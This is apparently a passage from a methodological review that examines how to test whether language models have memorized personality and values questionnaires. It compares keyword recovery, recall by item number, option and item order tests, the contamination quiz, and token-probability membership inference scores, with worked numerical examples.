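A model could have guessed some of these words, and it is hard to know how many. With its verb removed, the PVQ portrait quoted in the first section reads "It is important to her never to ___ anyone". The missing word is "annoy", but "hurt", "offend" and "upset" fit just as well, so a model that has never seen the item will sometimes be right. The PVQ's longer items give many such hints about the missing word, which may be why models restored 57% of its keywords but only about a third of those in the other questionnaires. The PVQ's high average is therefore weak evidence that models know it better.

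The task probably understates models' memory of the BFI, though it probably overstates their memory of the PVQ. Item 1 of the BFI is "Is talkative" and item 6 is "Is reserved". With the key word blanked out, both become "Is ___", and the prompt includes no item number or questionnaire name to tell them apart. A model that gives the same word both times must get at least one wrong, even if it has memorized the whole inventory.

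Comparing models helps a little in distinguishing recall from guessing. On the MFQ, GPT-5 restored 81% of the keywords, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52%, and none of the other 19 models more than 46%. GPT-5 might be better at guessing, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Low scores are less reliable. GPT-4.1 nano restored 45% of the PVQ's keywords in the first version of the study and 1% in the revision. Memorized text doesn't disappear from a model between runs, so something about the prompt, the output format or the service must have changed.

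### When the tasks disagree

If recall by number and keyword recovery both measured memory of the items, they should pick out the same models. Often they don't:

| Model and questionnaire | Recall requests refused | Grade of the other replies (out of 6) | Keywords restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BFI-44 | 98.5% | 1.50 | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, PVQ-40 | 97.9% | 2.00 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, PVQ-40 | 0% | 1.98 | 80% |
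| GPT-5, PVQ-40 | 16.0% | 2.77 | 88% |
| GPT-5, MFQ | 41.1% | 2.12 | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, BFI-44 | 97.7% | 1.00 | 23% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only two of 132 requests for BFI items but filled in nearly three quarters of the missing words. Han and colleagues attribute refusals to copyright concerns, which a request for one word apparently doesn't raise. Llama 3.1 405B refused just as often but restored few words, so the refusal rate can't be used to tell which models know the items. GPT-4o's refusal rate also varied by questionnaire, from 12.9% for BFI items to 42.5% for PVQ items and 99.0% for MFQ items.

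Refusals can't explain the results in the third row. Claude Sonnet 4.5 restored 80% of the PVQ keywords and answered every request for a PVQ item, but most of those answers were wrong. GPT-5 did nearly as badly on the MFQ items it agreed to recite. These models plausibly know the items but number them differently, though this is an inference and not a finding of the survey.

The MFQ shows how much differences in item numbering could affect the results. Its 6th and 22nd items are attention checks. A model that had memorized the 30 scored items perfectly, but without the checks, would recite item 7 when asked for item 6 and would be one or two places off for every number after that. It would give the wrong item for 27 of the 32 numbers. The PVQ also has a 21-item version with its own numbering. For the SD-3, Han and colleagues list 24 items, three fewer than the published questionnaire, so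 some of the numbers in their prompts may not match the published ones.

A researcher can easily check this by comparing each reply with every item in the questionnaire, not only the one the prompt asked for. If GPT-5's "item 7" matches the real item 8 almost word for word, the model has memorized the wording but misnumbered the item. Replies that match no item would suggest that the model guessed well on the keyword task.

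### Does placing an item under the right trait show memory?

Models in the survey scored highest on item-to-trait mapping, with an average F1 of 0.94. Han and colleagues call this *evaluation memorization* and, in the first version of their paper, took it to mean that models have already learned what each item measures.

Models can probably tell which trait an item measures, but they need not have learned it from the questionnaire. The prompt names the questionnaire, lists its traits and quotes the item, and for items like "Is talkative" common sense is enough to pick the trait. Psychologists usually write items to be easy to understand, which also makes them easy to classify. *semanticfa* (2026), a paper that introduces software for analyzing questionnaires without respondents, reviews evidence that the embeddings of items predict how people answer them. An item's wording therefore contains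 a good deal of information about what it measures, though the models that produce the embeddings may also have been trained on questionnaires.

The control that would settle the matter is a set of newly written items for the same traits:

1. Write new items in the style of the original, for example 44 short phrases that complete the BFI's stem, with the same number for each trait and the same share of reversed items.
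2. Give them to people, to check that they measure the intended traits and that readers who don't know the BFI find them as easy to classify as the originals.
3. Keep them offline until the test.
4. Give the model the old and new items with the same prompt, and compare its accuracy.

If a model places 42 of the 44 original items correctly and 41 of the new ones, its score on the originals is no evidence of memory. If it places only 33 of the new ones correctly, memory would be the obvious explanation for the gap. Because accuracy on the originals is close to the maximum, the most informative items are the ones a naive reader would get wrong, such as the BFI's item about routine work.

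The same items would be even more useful for the keyword task, where nobody knows the guessing rate. A model that restores 80% of the keywords in the MFQ but only 30% of those in new items of equal difficulty has very likely memorized much of the MFQ.

The closest existing comparison is in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) by Song, Choi and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Han's. They asked models to name the trait or value behind items from two established questionnaires, the BFI and PVQ, and from a newer dataset called Value Portrait. F1 scores were between 0.69 and 0.83 for the established questionnaires and between 0.05 and 0.11 for Value Portrait.

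Memorization would produce a drop like this, but the new items differ from the old ones in more than age. Value Portrait consists of 104 real questions from Reddit, the advice column Dear Abby and conversations with chatbots, each with five possible replies. For each reply, 681 people rated how similar it was to their own thinking. A reply was tagged with a value, such as security, if the people who identified with it also tended to score high on that value in a questionnaire (a correlation of at least 0.30). A reply can therefore earn the security tag without mentioning anything related to security, and even a careful human reader might not see the connection.

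Song and colleagues attribute the difference to explicit cues in the established items about what they measure, which they say models use to answer in socially desirable ways. When they rewrote these items to make the trait less obvious, the models answered less consistently across items for the same trait. That supports their explanation, but the rewriting also removed the familiar wording, so the experiment can't separate using the cues from remembering the items. Testing models on new items with equally explicit cues could separate the two.

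### Knowing the scoring key

Scoring rules are specific to each questionnaire, so scoring could be a better test of memory if the prompts had not supplied most of the answer. Each prompt gave the model the item, its trait and the answer options, and told it to reverse-code where the item required it. Given "Is reserved" and "Extraversion", a model only has to notice that reserved people are not extraverted to work out that the item is reverse-coded.

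Reversing a five-point scale changes its points by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, or 2.4 on average. The BFI has 16 reversed items out of 44, so a model that ignored reversal would have an average error of 2.4 × 16 / 44, or 0.87. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had an error of 0.87 on the BFI in the first version of the study, so it probably ignored reversal. The average error in the revision was 0.41, which means that most models reversed most items correctly. Doing this requires understanding the items, and would require memory only for items whose direction is unclear.

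The PVQ and MFQ have no reversed items, so a model can score them by numbering the options in order. Still, the average error was largest on the MFQ, possibly because the prompt said that all scores are positive integers, while the MFQ's published scale starts at 0. Llama 3.1 405B had errors between 2.2 and 2.4 on all four questionnaires, which is worse than random numbers would do. Ignorance of the scoring rules can't produce errors that large, so the model must have misread the task systematically.

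A fairer test of memory would ask a model which BFI items are reverse-scored without showing it the items. For extraversion, these are items 6, 21 and 31, and a model couldn't work out those numbers from an understanding of personality. If it can list the numbers for all five traits, it has memorized the scoring key.

Hitting a target score raises the same difficulty. The average error on the BFI was 0.37, against 1.7 for random choices and 0.97 for a model that ignored reversal. But a person who had never seen the BFI could also pick the most extraverted answer to each item when told to. The result still matters because it shows that a model could present any profile, including one that fits what the researcher seems to be looking for, without having memorized anything. The task doesn't test whether models do this when nobody asks them to.

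### A recall test in Lithuanian

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) found almost no recall in a larger and more recent survey, *Plausible but Not Valid*. They tested whether models can stand in for human survey respondents, using answers from 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 items about work performance, engagement at work and attitudes toward change. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, with details such as age, role and education, and had the models answer the items in Lithuanian as those people. A score from 0 to 1 measured how closely the statistical patterns in a model's answers matched the human data. The best model scored 0.81, while the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89.

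Models may have scored well because they had memorized the questionnaires, so the researchers tested recall with two prompts. The first asked for an item by questionnaire name and number, as in Han's survey. The second showed an item and asked for the next one, so the model needed to know the order of the items but not their numbers. The researchers counted a reply as high recall if its edit distance from the published Lithuanian wording was at most 0.30 of the length.

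Qwen3.5 397B had the highest rate of high-recall replies, at 4.7% (three of 64 items). Five models reached 3.1% (two items), and 22 of the 37 had none. Across models, the rank correlation between recall and similarity to the human data was -0.04.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that verbatim memorization did not drive the ranking. The low recall rates support this, to the extent that the prompts could elicit what the models had memorized. The correlation adds very little evidence because recall hardly varied between models. More than half had a recall rate of zero and the best recalled about three items, so a correlation could not have revealed a relationship even if there were one.

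The result is also consistent with GPT-5's recall of the BFI, because the Lithuanian items are much less widely available. They are public mainly through one master's thesis, for which Šarkauskaitė collected the data in 2020. The thesis also supplied the translation of the scale on attitudes toward change and a new scale on engagement with change. Several Lithuanian translations of the engagement questionnaire exist, so a model that had memorized a different translation from the one tested would fail.

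When they failed to reproduce the items, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models and Anthropic's Claude models mostly replied that they didn't know. Several Gemini and open-weight models invented items, which were single Lithuanian sentences on the right subject, typically at an edit distance of 0.7 to 0.9 from the real ones. GLM-5.1 wrote out its reasoning in English, noted that the performance questionnaire has 18 items, and began to list them in wording that fitted the English original, so it had some information about the questionnaire but could not turn it into the published Lithuanian sentences.

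Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė acknowledge that a model may have trained on the English versions, or on papers that cite them, and may apply that knowledge to Lithuanian items it has never seen. This seems quite likely. When the researchers gave models the same profiles with the questionnaire in English, the average answers to each item in the two languages correlated at 0.89. They differed by 0.26 points on average, about five times the difference between two runs in the same language. Whatever shapes the answers in one language mostly carries over to the other, whether it is an understanding of the items or knowledge of the questionnaire. To rule out the second possibility, the researchers propose writing a questionnaire with 12 subscales from scratch, which would be the missing control on a larger scale.

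### Recognizing a test and knowing its contents

Partial knowledge like GLM-5.1's is probably common. Other studies from 2026 have asked models directly what they know about a test or a publication, with mixed results.

*GenPT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what models recall of projective tests, such as the Rorschach inkblots. In these tests, a person interprets an ambiguous picture or finishes a sentence, and a psychologist draws conclusions from the response. The researchers asked models to identify the classic tests, give the standard interpretations and show that they knew the scoring. They took the replies as confirmation that the tests are in the training data, and replaced the test materials with 28 new scenes, 13 new inkblots and 97 new sentence openings. A model can't recall what people usually see in a new inkblot, but it can still recognize that it is taking an inkblot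 test. It may also know the established clinical scoring systems that the researchers adapted.

A model's report that it recognizes something also needs checking. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it recalled each of 180 published papers and how large the paper's main effect was, measured as Cohen's *d* (the difference between two groups in standard deviations). The model reported recalling 14 papers, but none of the effect sizes it gave for them was within 0.20 of the published value. Similarly, a model that correctly names the MFQ may be unable to recall the average scores listed on the questionnaire's scoring sheet.

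## Guessing the order of options and items

A model that has memorized a questionnaire's wording may still refuse to recite it or may get the numbering wrong. Some memorization tests therefore don't require reciting the whole questionnaire. A researcher can hide one answer option and ask the model to restore it, ask the model to pick the original wording from a set of altered copies, or measure whether the model assigns a higher probability to the published order of a test than to other orders. Computer scientists developed these methods for ability tests, mostly multiple-choice exams. No study appears to have applied any of them to a questionnaire on values or personality, so we can only infer how useful they would be there.

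### Restoring a hidden answer option

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, introduced a method called TS-Guessing, short for "testset slot guessing":

1. Take a multiple-choice question and replace one of its wrong options with a blank.
2. Show the model the question, the correct answer and the other wrong options, and ask it to fill in the blank.
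3. Count how often the reply matches the hidden option exactly.

Knowing the subject is enough to answer a question correctly, but it shouldn't be enough to reproduce a particular wrong option, because there are usually many possible wrong answers. In one example, the question asks which option is not a nonstate actor that threatens the United States, and the correct answer is China. ChatGPT filled in a missing wrong option with "Drug traffickers", exactly as in the original.

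Some wrong options are easy to guess, so Deng and colleagues first removed questions with yes/no or true/false options and questions with two very similar options. They then tested models that are now several generations old. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, ChatGPT restored 52% of the hidden options and GPT-4 restored 57%, while two small open models managed at most 1%. After the researchers trained ChatGPT on the MMLU test questions, it restored nearly 100%. This shows that contamination raises the score, but a model might still reach 57% without it. The study could not rule this out because it had no comparison questions that the models could not have seen.

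*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) provides such a comparison for more recent models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 restored hidden options much less often in newly generated questions on machine learning and finance than in three public benchmarks. The models may have memorized the public benchmarks, but the new questions were also produced by a different process, and their wrong options may be harder to guess.

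Results also depend on the scoring rule. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, ran the test on 513 MMLU questions with six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. On average, the models restored only 14.2% of the hidden options exactly. The headline figure is 72.5% because the researchers flagged a question if the reply shared at least half its words with the hidden option, or if the model restored a single word blanked out of the question. They compared the single-word results only with random guesses, which is also a weakness of the keyword task in Han's survey.

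DeepSeek-R1 had the most partial matches, at 76.6%, but no exact matches on either task. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as a special, distributed kind of memorization. A more mundane possibility is that the model wrote long replies, which would contain many of the right words without matching the hidden option exactly.

Most value items have no answer option that would be hard to guess if it were hidden. Anyone can fill the blank in "disagree strongly, disagree a little, ___, agree a little, agree strongly". Deng's group removed questions with yes/no answers, a format that some dilemmas share. The method could work for questionnaires that have different options for each item, such as the Beck Depression Inventory. Each of its 21 questions offers four statements of increasing severity, and one statement in the first question is "I am sad all the time and I can't snap out of it". A model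 that produced "I can't snap out of it" when given only the other three statements would probably have memorized the words.

### Picking the original from altered copies

In *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023), Golchin and Surdeanu had models recognize a text instead of reproducing it. GPT-4 wrote four altered copies of each text by replacing words with synonyms. Models then had to pick which text came from the dataset. Options A to D were the original and three of the copies, and option E was "none of the provided options".

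The main difficulty is *position bias*, a tendency to choose an option because of where it stands or how it is labeled. If a model likes option A, it will seem to recognize every text whose original is in position A. Golchin and Surdeanu correct for this in three steps:

1. Give the model a quiz in which options A to D are all altered copies, and count how often it picks each position. Any position that it picks less than 20% of the time is "non-preferred".
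2. Put the originals in a non-preferred position and repeat the quiz. Do this for each non-preferred position in turn.
3. Take the highest share of originals picked as the upper estimate of contamination. For the lower estimate, calculate (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is that highest share and *p*ₑ is how often the model picked the same position when it held an altered copy.

For 100 items from AG News, a set of news texts, GPT-4 picked A 29 times and E 71 times when all four texts were altered copies. With the originals in position B, it picked B 88 times. With the same originals in positions C and D, it picked them 80 and 75 times, so position affected its choices even for texts it seemed to recognize. Because GPT-4 never picked B when all four texts were altered, the lower estimate for B is the same as the upper one, 88%. The correction makes more difference for GPT-3.5 on film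 reviews, where the upper estimate was 55% and the lower one 46%. By the formula, GPT-3.5 must have picked the same position 16% of the time when the originals were absent.

Golchin and Surdeanu also trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two new datasets. The models then picked the original for 70% to 87% of the items they had trained on. In a separate quiz on other items from the same datasets, they picked the original for only 2% to 5%.

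When half of the quiz items came from the training set, the estimates were between 47% and 49%, close to the correct 50%. But the reported error rates show that some of this accuracy was luck. On one dataset, GPT-3.5 picked the original for 48 of 100 items. It had trained on 35 of those 48 and had never seen the other 13. It also missed 15 items that it had trained on. The two kinds of error nearly cancel in the total, but they would matter to a researcher who wants to know whether the model trained on a particular item.

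The correction also doesn't remove a second bias. Swapping in synonyms can make text sound stilted, so a model may pick the original because it reads better. Step 1 can't measure this preference because it contains no originals. In experiments with known training text, models chose an author's wording over a one-word edit whether or not they had been trained on the text. This bias makes it hard to interpret GPT-4's high upper estimates on public datasets, which reach 95% for one set of news summaries. GPT-4 also wrote the altered copies and might recognize its own style.

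One clear advantage of the quiz for questionnaires is that the model only has to answer with a letter. A later version of GPT-4 often declined to complete dataset texts but still answered the quiz questions. The quiz could therefore help with instruments like the MFQ, whose items GPT-4o almost always refused to recite.

Short items are a problem, however, because a model could pick the original simply as the plainest phrase, for example if the alternatives to "Is talkative" are "Is chatty", "Is loquacious" and "Is garrulous". The PVQ's longer portraits are more suitable. In either case, the researcher should run the same quiz on newly written items and check how often the model picks the original wording.

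### Position bias in questionnaire answers

Position bias also affects ordinary questionnaire answers, and it can look like memory of the published layout. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) measured a broader bias, the tendency to answer towards one end of a scale or choose a particular labeled option regardless of the content. They gave 56 chat-tuned models a 300-item personality inventory in which roughly half the items were reverse-scored.

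Reversed items help separate this bias from a trait. Someone who worries a lot should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". If a respondent averages 4 out of 5 on both kinds of item, the answers show a preference for agreeing but not how much the respondent worries. Half the difference between the two averages measures the trait, and their midpoint minus the middle of the scale measures the bias. In this example, the trait estimate is 0, which is neutral, and the bias is +1.

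Among 20,993 people, those who agreed more with the regular items agreed less with the reversed ones, with correlations between -0.69 and -0.82 for the five traits. Across models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of the differences between models to response bias, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Five models gave the same number for all 300 items. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones but more biased than people.

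An experiment by Schelb and colleagues shows how much the order of the options can matter. They gave GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B two versions of the Beck Depression Inventory. The regular version labels the options from 0 (no symptom) to 3 (most severe). The reversed version puts the most severe statement first and labels it 0. The researchers then converted the reversed answers back to the original scale.

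In the regular version, Qwen's score was normal, GPT-4o mini's suggested a mild mood disturbance, and Llama's indicated moderate depression. Reversing the options raised Qwen's score slightly and significantly lowered the scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama, moving both into different severity categories.

The experiment didn't test for memorization, and its results can be explained without it. If a model leans towards later options or higher numbers, its score will be too high in the regular version and too low in the reversed one. GPT-4o mini and Llama show this pattern, and a slight lean towards earlier options or lower numbers would explain Qwen's results. A model that had memorized 0 as the healthy answer and kept choosing it would instead score higher in the reversed version, where 0 marks the most severe statement.

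The experiment changed the order and the labels together, so it can't show which of them affected the models' answers. Two more versions, each changing only one, would separate the effects. Testing for memorization would also require newly written items with the same kind of options. A shift of the same size on the new items would suggest position bias, while a much larger shift on the Beck items would suggest that the familiar layout matters.

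### Comparing the published order with shuffled ones

Order tests avoid asking the model for an answer. The questions in a benchmark often stand in an arbitrary order, so a model that has never trained on the benchmark should have no reason to favor the published one. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test:

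1. Join all the items in their published order and calculate the log-probability of the whole text under the model.
2. Shuffle the items *m* times and calculate the log-probability of each shuffled text.
3. Calculate *p* = (1 + number of shuffled texts that are more probable than the published one) / (*m* + 1).

This formula is almost the same as the one for comparing a completion with controls, and with 99 shuffles the lowest possible *p* is again 0.01. The shuffled texts are almost ideal controls because they contain the same items, so easy vocabulary or a familiar subject helps them as much as it helps the published version.

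To reach smaller *p*-values, Oren and colleagues divided the dataset into groups of neighboring items and shuffled the items within each group. For each group, they subtracted the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. They then used a *t*-test to check whether the average difference was greater than zero.

The researchers tried both methods on a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia and ten test sets of roughly 500 to 1,500 items. The methods detected all seven sets that appeared at least 10 times in the training text, but none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, test sets became detectable at around four copies. When the researchers tested public models of the time, such as Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, they found little evidence of contamination.

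*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) later applied the grouped version to 14 models and four benchmarks, and identified OLMo 7B as contaminated with the TruthfulQA benchmark because *p* was below 0.05. With 56 combinations of model and benchmark, about three should fall below 0.05 by chance.

The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the published order is arbitrary. Oren's group excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files because even models that could not have trained on them assigned their published order a suspiciously high probability.

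*Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (Ni, Kong and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to the answer options of a single question. Four options have 24 possible orders. The test flags a question if the model assigns the published order the highest probability, which should happen by chance in 1/24 of cases, or about 4%.

Ni and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 500 MMLU questions, then applied the test to those questions and 500 others. The test correctly classified 71% of the 1,000 questions as trained on or not after one pass through the training questions, and 91% after ten. The reported figures imply that after one pass it flagged about 20% of the questions outside the training set, five times the chance rate. Llama 2 may already have been trained on some of them, or their published order may not be arbitrary, since exam writers often list numbers in ascending order and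 put "all of the above" last. With a Chinese benchmark and a different model, the false-alarm rate was about 6%, but the test detected only 26% of the trained questions after one pass.

The most striking result among 35 open models was for Qwen2 72B on a Chinese medical exam, where the test flagged 42% of the questions. Five options can be ordered in 120 ways, so the test would flag less than 1% of the questions by chance.

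Trying every order takes much more computation as the number of options grows, since ten options have over 3.6 million orders. Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, therefore showed the model only two options at a time, which leaves 90 ordered pairs. After ten training passes over the leaked questions, the method detected them with an F1 between 0.83 and 0.97, depending on the model and benchmark. Half the questions had leaked, so a test that flagged everything would score 0.67. Because different pairs contain different words, comparing them no longer isolates the effect of order.

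### How many orders a value item has

A single value item has too few orders for these tests, or else the published order is one that a model would favor anyway.

| What the researcher shuffles | Possible orders | Smallest possible *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Two options of a yes/no dilemma | 2 | 0.5 |
| Four options of one question | 24 | 0.042 |
| Five points of a rating scale | 120 | 0.008 |
| Sequence of the 44 BFI items | about 2.7 × 10⁵⁴ | 0.001 with 999 shuffles |

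A single yes/no dilemma can't give a *p* below 1/2, because the test assumes that a model that has never seen the dilemma has an even chance of favoring the published order. Combining dilemmas lowers *p*. If a model favored the published order in all of five dilemmas, *p* would be 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. But English writers nearly always put "yes" before "no", so a model may favor that order without having memorized any of the dilemmas. Adding more dilemmas would only produce stronger evidence of that habit.

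Rating scales have the same problem, even though five options can be arranged in 120 orders. If a model gives the BFI's options the highest probability when they run from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly", the test yields *p* = 0.008. But nearly all agreement scales run in this order, so a model would favor it even for a newly written statement. The Beck inventory's options also follow a natural order, from mild to severe. A preference for the published order is evidence of memory only if nothing other than the published text would produce it.

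### The item sequence as a better target

The order of items in a questionnaire comes much closer to meeting that condition. General knowledge gives no reason to put "Is talkative" before "Tends to find fault with others", and there are far more possible orders than anyone could test.

But the BFI's order partly follows a pattern. Its first 40 items rotate through extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness, in that order, eight times. A model that never trained on the BFI might pick up this pattern while processing the list, which would make the next item easier to predict. Ordinary shuffling breaks the pattern, so the published order could stand out even if the model hadn't memorized it.

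To avoid this, a researcher can swap items only with others that measure the same trait, so that every shuffled version keeps the same rotation of traits. If the last four items stay in place, this leaves about 10²³ possible orders. Swapping regular items only with regular ones, and reversed items only with reversed ones, still leaves about 10¹⁵. As a further check, the researcher could write a new 44-item questionnaire with the same structure, choose one of its orders at random as the "published" one, and run the same test, in which a model should show no preference for that order.

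This test and the option-order tests need log-probabilities, so they are practical mainly for open-weight models. Masked options and the quiz need only text output. For closed models, the nearest equivalent is to show an item and ask for the next one, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did with Lithuanian questionnaires. GPT-5's near-perfect recall of BFI items by number is already good evidence that it has memorized their order.

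The test's sensitivity for a questionnaire is uncertain. The BFI has probably appeared in training text far more often than the four copies Oren's group needed, but their datasets had hundreds of items, and the BFI's 44 short phrases contain much less information about order. The test could also miss a questionnaire if the model trained on versions with different orders, as with the PVQ's 40-item and 21-item forms, because the model may have memorized many of the items without strongly favoring any one order.

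## Token probabilities and membership inference on one-sentence items

A researcher who can see a model's token probabilities can run a published item through the model and check how much probability it assigns to each token. The model doesn't write anything in this test, so it can't refuse or misnumber an item. Most attempts to infer whether a text was in the training data (membership inference) start from these probabilities.

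But computer scientists developed these methods on passages of up to several hundred words, and many questionnaire items have about ten. With items that short, one or two words can determine the result.

### Five scores

Let *N* be the number of tokens in a text, and *p*ᵢ the probability the model assigns to token *i* given the tokens before it. The five most common scores are:

| Score | Formula | Sign of membership |
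|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, *L* | −(1/*N*) × sum of ln *p*ᵢ over all tokens | Low |
| Loss relative to a reference model | *L* − *L* of the same text under a second model | Low |
| Loss relative to compressed length | *L* / length of the text after file compression | Low |
| Min-K% | Average of ln *p*ᵢ over the k% least likely tokens | High |
| Min-K%++ | The same average, with (ln *p*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ in place of ln *p*ᵢ | High |

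Mean loss is the obvious score to start with, because training lowers the loss on the training text. But ordinary English that wasn't in the training text can also have a low loss, and the next two scores are meant to correct for this.

Subtracting a reference model's loss corrects for how easy a text is to predict in general, but only if the reference model did not train on that text. This is a serious problem for famous items. If both models have memorized the BFI, their losses nearly cancel and the items look like non-members. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found it hard to choose a good reference model even for ordinary web text, because developers who collect web pages independently end up with many of the same pages.

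Compressed length is a rough measure of how repetitive a text is. A compression program can remove almost nothing from a short phrase, so for questionnaire items this score is mostly the loss divided by the number of letters. If two items have the same mean loss, the longer one will look more like a member of the training set.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) introduced Min-K% in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. They hypothesized that an unseen text usually contains more words to which the model assigns very low probability than a text from the training data does. The score therefore averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable *k*% of tokens. Shi and colleagues tried values of *k* from 10 to 50 on a separate set of texts and chose 20. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% tends to misclassify unseen texts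 as training data when they consist of common words. Questionnaire writers choose common words on purpose, so this error may affect their items.

Min-K%++ adjusts each token's log-probability for the model's uncertainty at that position. It subtracts *μ*ᵢ, the average log-probability of all the tokens that could have come next, weighted by their probabilities, and divides by *σ*ᵢ, the standard deviation. Suppose the actual token has a probability of 0.02, so its log-probability is -3.91. After "someone who is", where hundreds of adjectives could follow, *μ* might be -4.0 and *σ* 1.5. The standardized value is then 0.06, which is unremarkable. At a position where a different word has nearly all the probability, *μ* might be -0.2 and *σ* 0.9, and the same token probability gives -4.1. The method seems well suited to questionnaires, whose key words often appear where many other words could fit.

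### Choosing a cutoff

To set a cutoff for GPT-3, Shi and colleagues used 50 books that a related model was known to have memorized and 50 books first published in 2023. They took 100 passages of 512 words from each book and chose the cutoff that classified the most passages correctly. Researchers also commonly fix the false-positive rate, for example at 5%, and report the share of members detected at that rate.

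A cutoff that works for one kind of text may fail for another. In *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2024) chose cutoffs separately for many samples of text and found that the cutoffs changed with the subject area and the size of the model, and sometimes between samples from the same area. So a researcher can't apply a cutoff chosen on 512-word book passages to the BFI. The cutoff would have to come from short self-descriptions that the model can't have seen, such as the newly written items proposed earlier for the keyword task.

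### A ten-token item

Item 21 of the BFI, with its stem, reads "I see myself as someone who tends to be quiet". Suppose each word is one token and the model assigns these (invented) probabilities:

| I | see | myself | as | someone | who | tends | to | be | quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

With *k* = 20, only the two least likely of the ten tokens count. These are "quiet" and "tends", so

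Min-K% = (ln 0.02 + ln 0.10) / 2 = (−3.91 − 2.30) / 2 = −3.11.

If the probability of "quiet" were 0.20 and everything else stayed the same, the score would be (−1.61 − 2.30) / 2 = −1.96. With a cutoff of −2.5, changing this one probability would change the verdict from non-member to member. The mean loss would change much less, from 1.11 to 0.88, because it averages over all ten tokens.

Memorization could raise the probability of "quiet" in the BFI item "Tends to be quiet", but so could many other things. The BFI also includes "Tends to be lazy" and "Tends to be disorganized". Even if a model had trained on all three items equally often, their scores would differ because some of these adjectives follow "tends to be" more often than others. A model that had never seen the BFI would also rank them by how common they are in that position.

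The problem is worse without the stem. "Tends to be quiet" has four tokens, and 20% of four is less than one, so the score would be the log-probability of a single token.

Testing an item on its own may also miss memorization. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of membership inference on language models, note that short sequences rarely appear in isolation during training, because other text usually comes before them. Item 21 of the BFI, for example, normally follows item 20. A model might predict it almost perfectly in that position and still assign it a low probability when no text precedes it. Adding the preceding items would restore the context, but it would also make unseen items easier to predict, because the earlier items indicate what kind of phrase comes next.

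### Why length matters

A simple calculation shows how much harder detection is for short texts. Suppose training on a text lowers its loss by *δ* per token on average, and the losses of individual tokens vary around their average with a standard deviation of *s*. If the tokens vary independently, the noise in the mean loss shrinks with the square root of the text's length, and

AUC = Φ(*δ* × √*N* / (*s* × √2)),

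where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With *δ* = 0.2 and *s* = 2.5 (again invented), the AUC is 0.57 for 10 tokens, 0.66 for 50 and 0.81 for 250. The true figures would probably be lower, since some texts are harder than others throughout, and that kind of variation doesn't average out within a text.

In most experiments, membership is easier to detect in longer texts. Shi and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiMIA from Wikipedia pages about events, with 394 pages from before 2017 as members and 394 pages about events from 2023 onwards as non-members. They cut the pages to 32, 64, 128 or 256 words and found that the AUC of every score they compared rose with length.

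Kaneko, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks*, repeated the comparison with four models of six to seven billion parameters. They added a method that needs no probabilities. It works like the n-gram coverage attack, but samples only ten continuations and counts single words from the second half of the text instead of longer runs. Averaged over the four models, the AUCs were:

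| Score | 32 words | 64 words | 128 words | 256 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Loss relative to compressed length | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Min-K% | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Sampled continuations | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The probability scores improve only a little with length, and all three dip at 64 words. The sampling method improves much more. At 32 words, it has only 16 words to match and is barely better than chance.

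Chen and colleagues studied length more systematically, in 4,860 experiments per method on texts of up to 1,000 tokens. The correlation between AUC and length, averaged over three subject areas and three ways of selecting texts, was 0.56 for Min-K%++, 0.29 for Min-K% and 0.17 for mean loss. For the sampling method it was negative (-0.18), contrary to Kaneko's result. Chen and colleagues suggest that in long texts the sampled continuations drift away from the original whether or not the model trained on it. Kaneko's texts may have been too short for this to happen.

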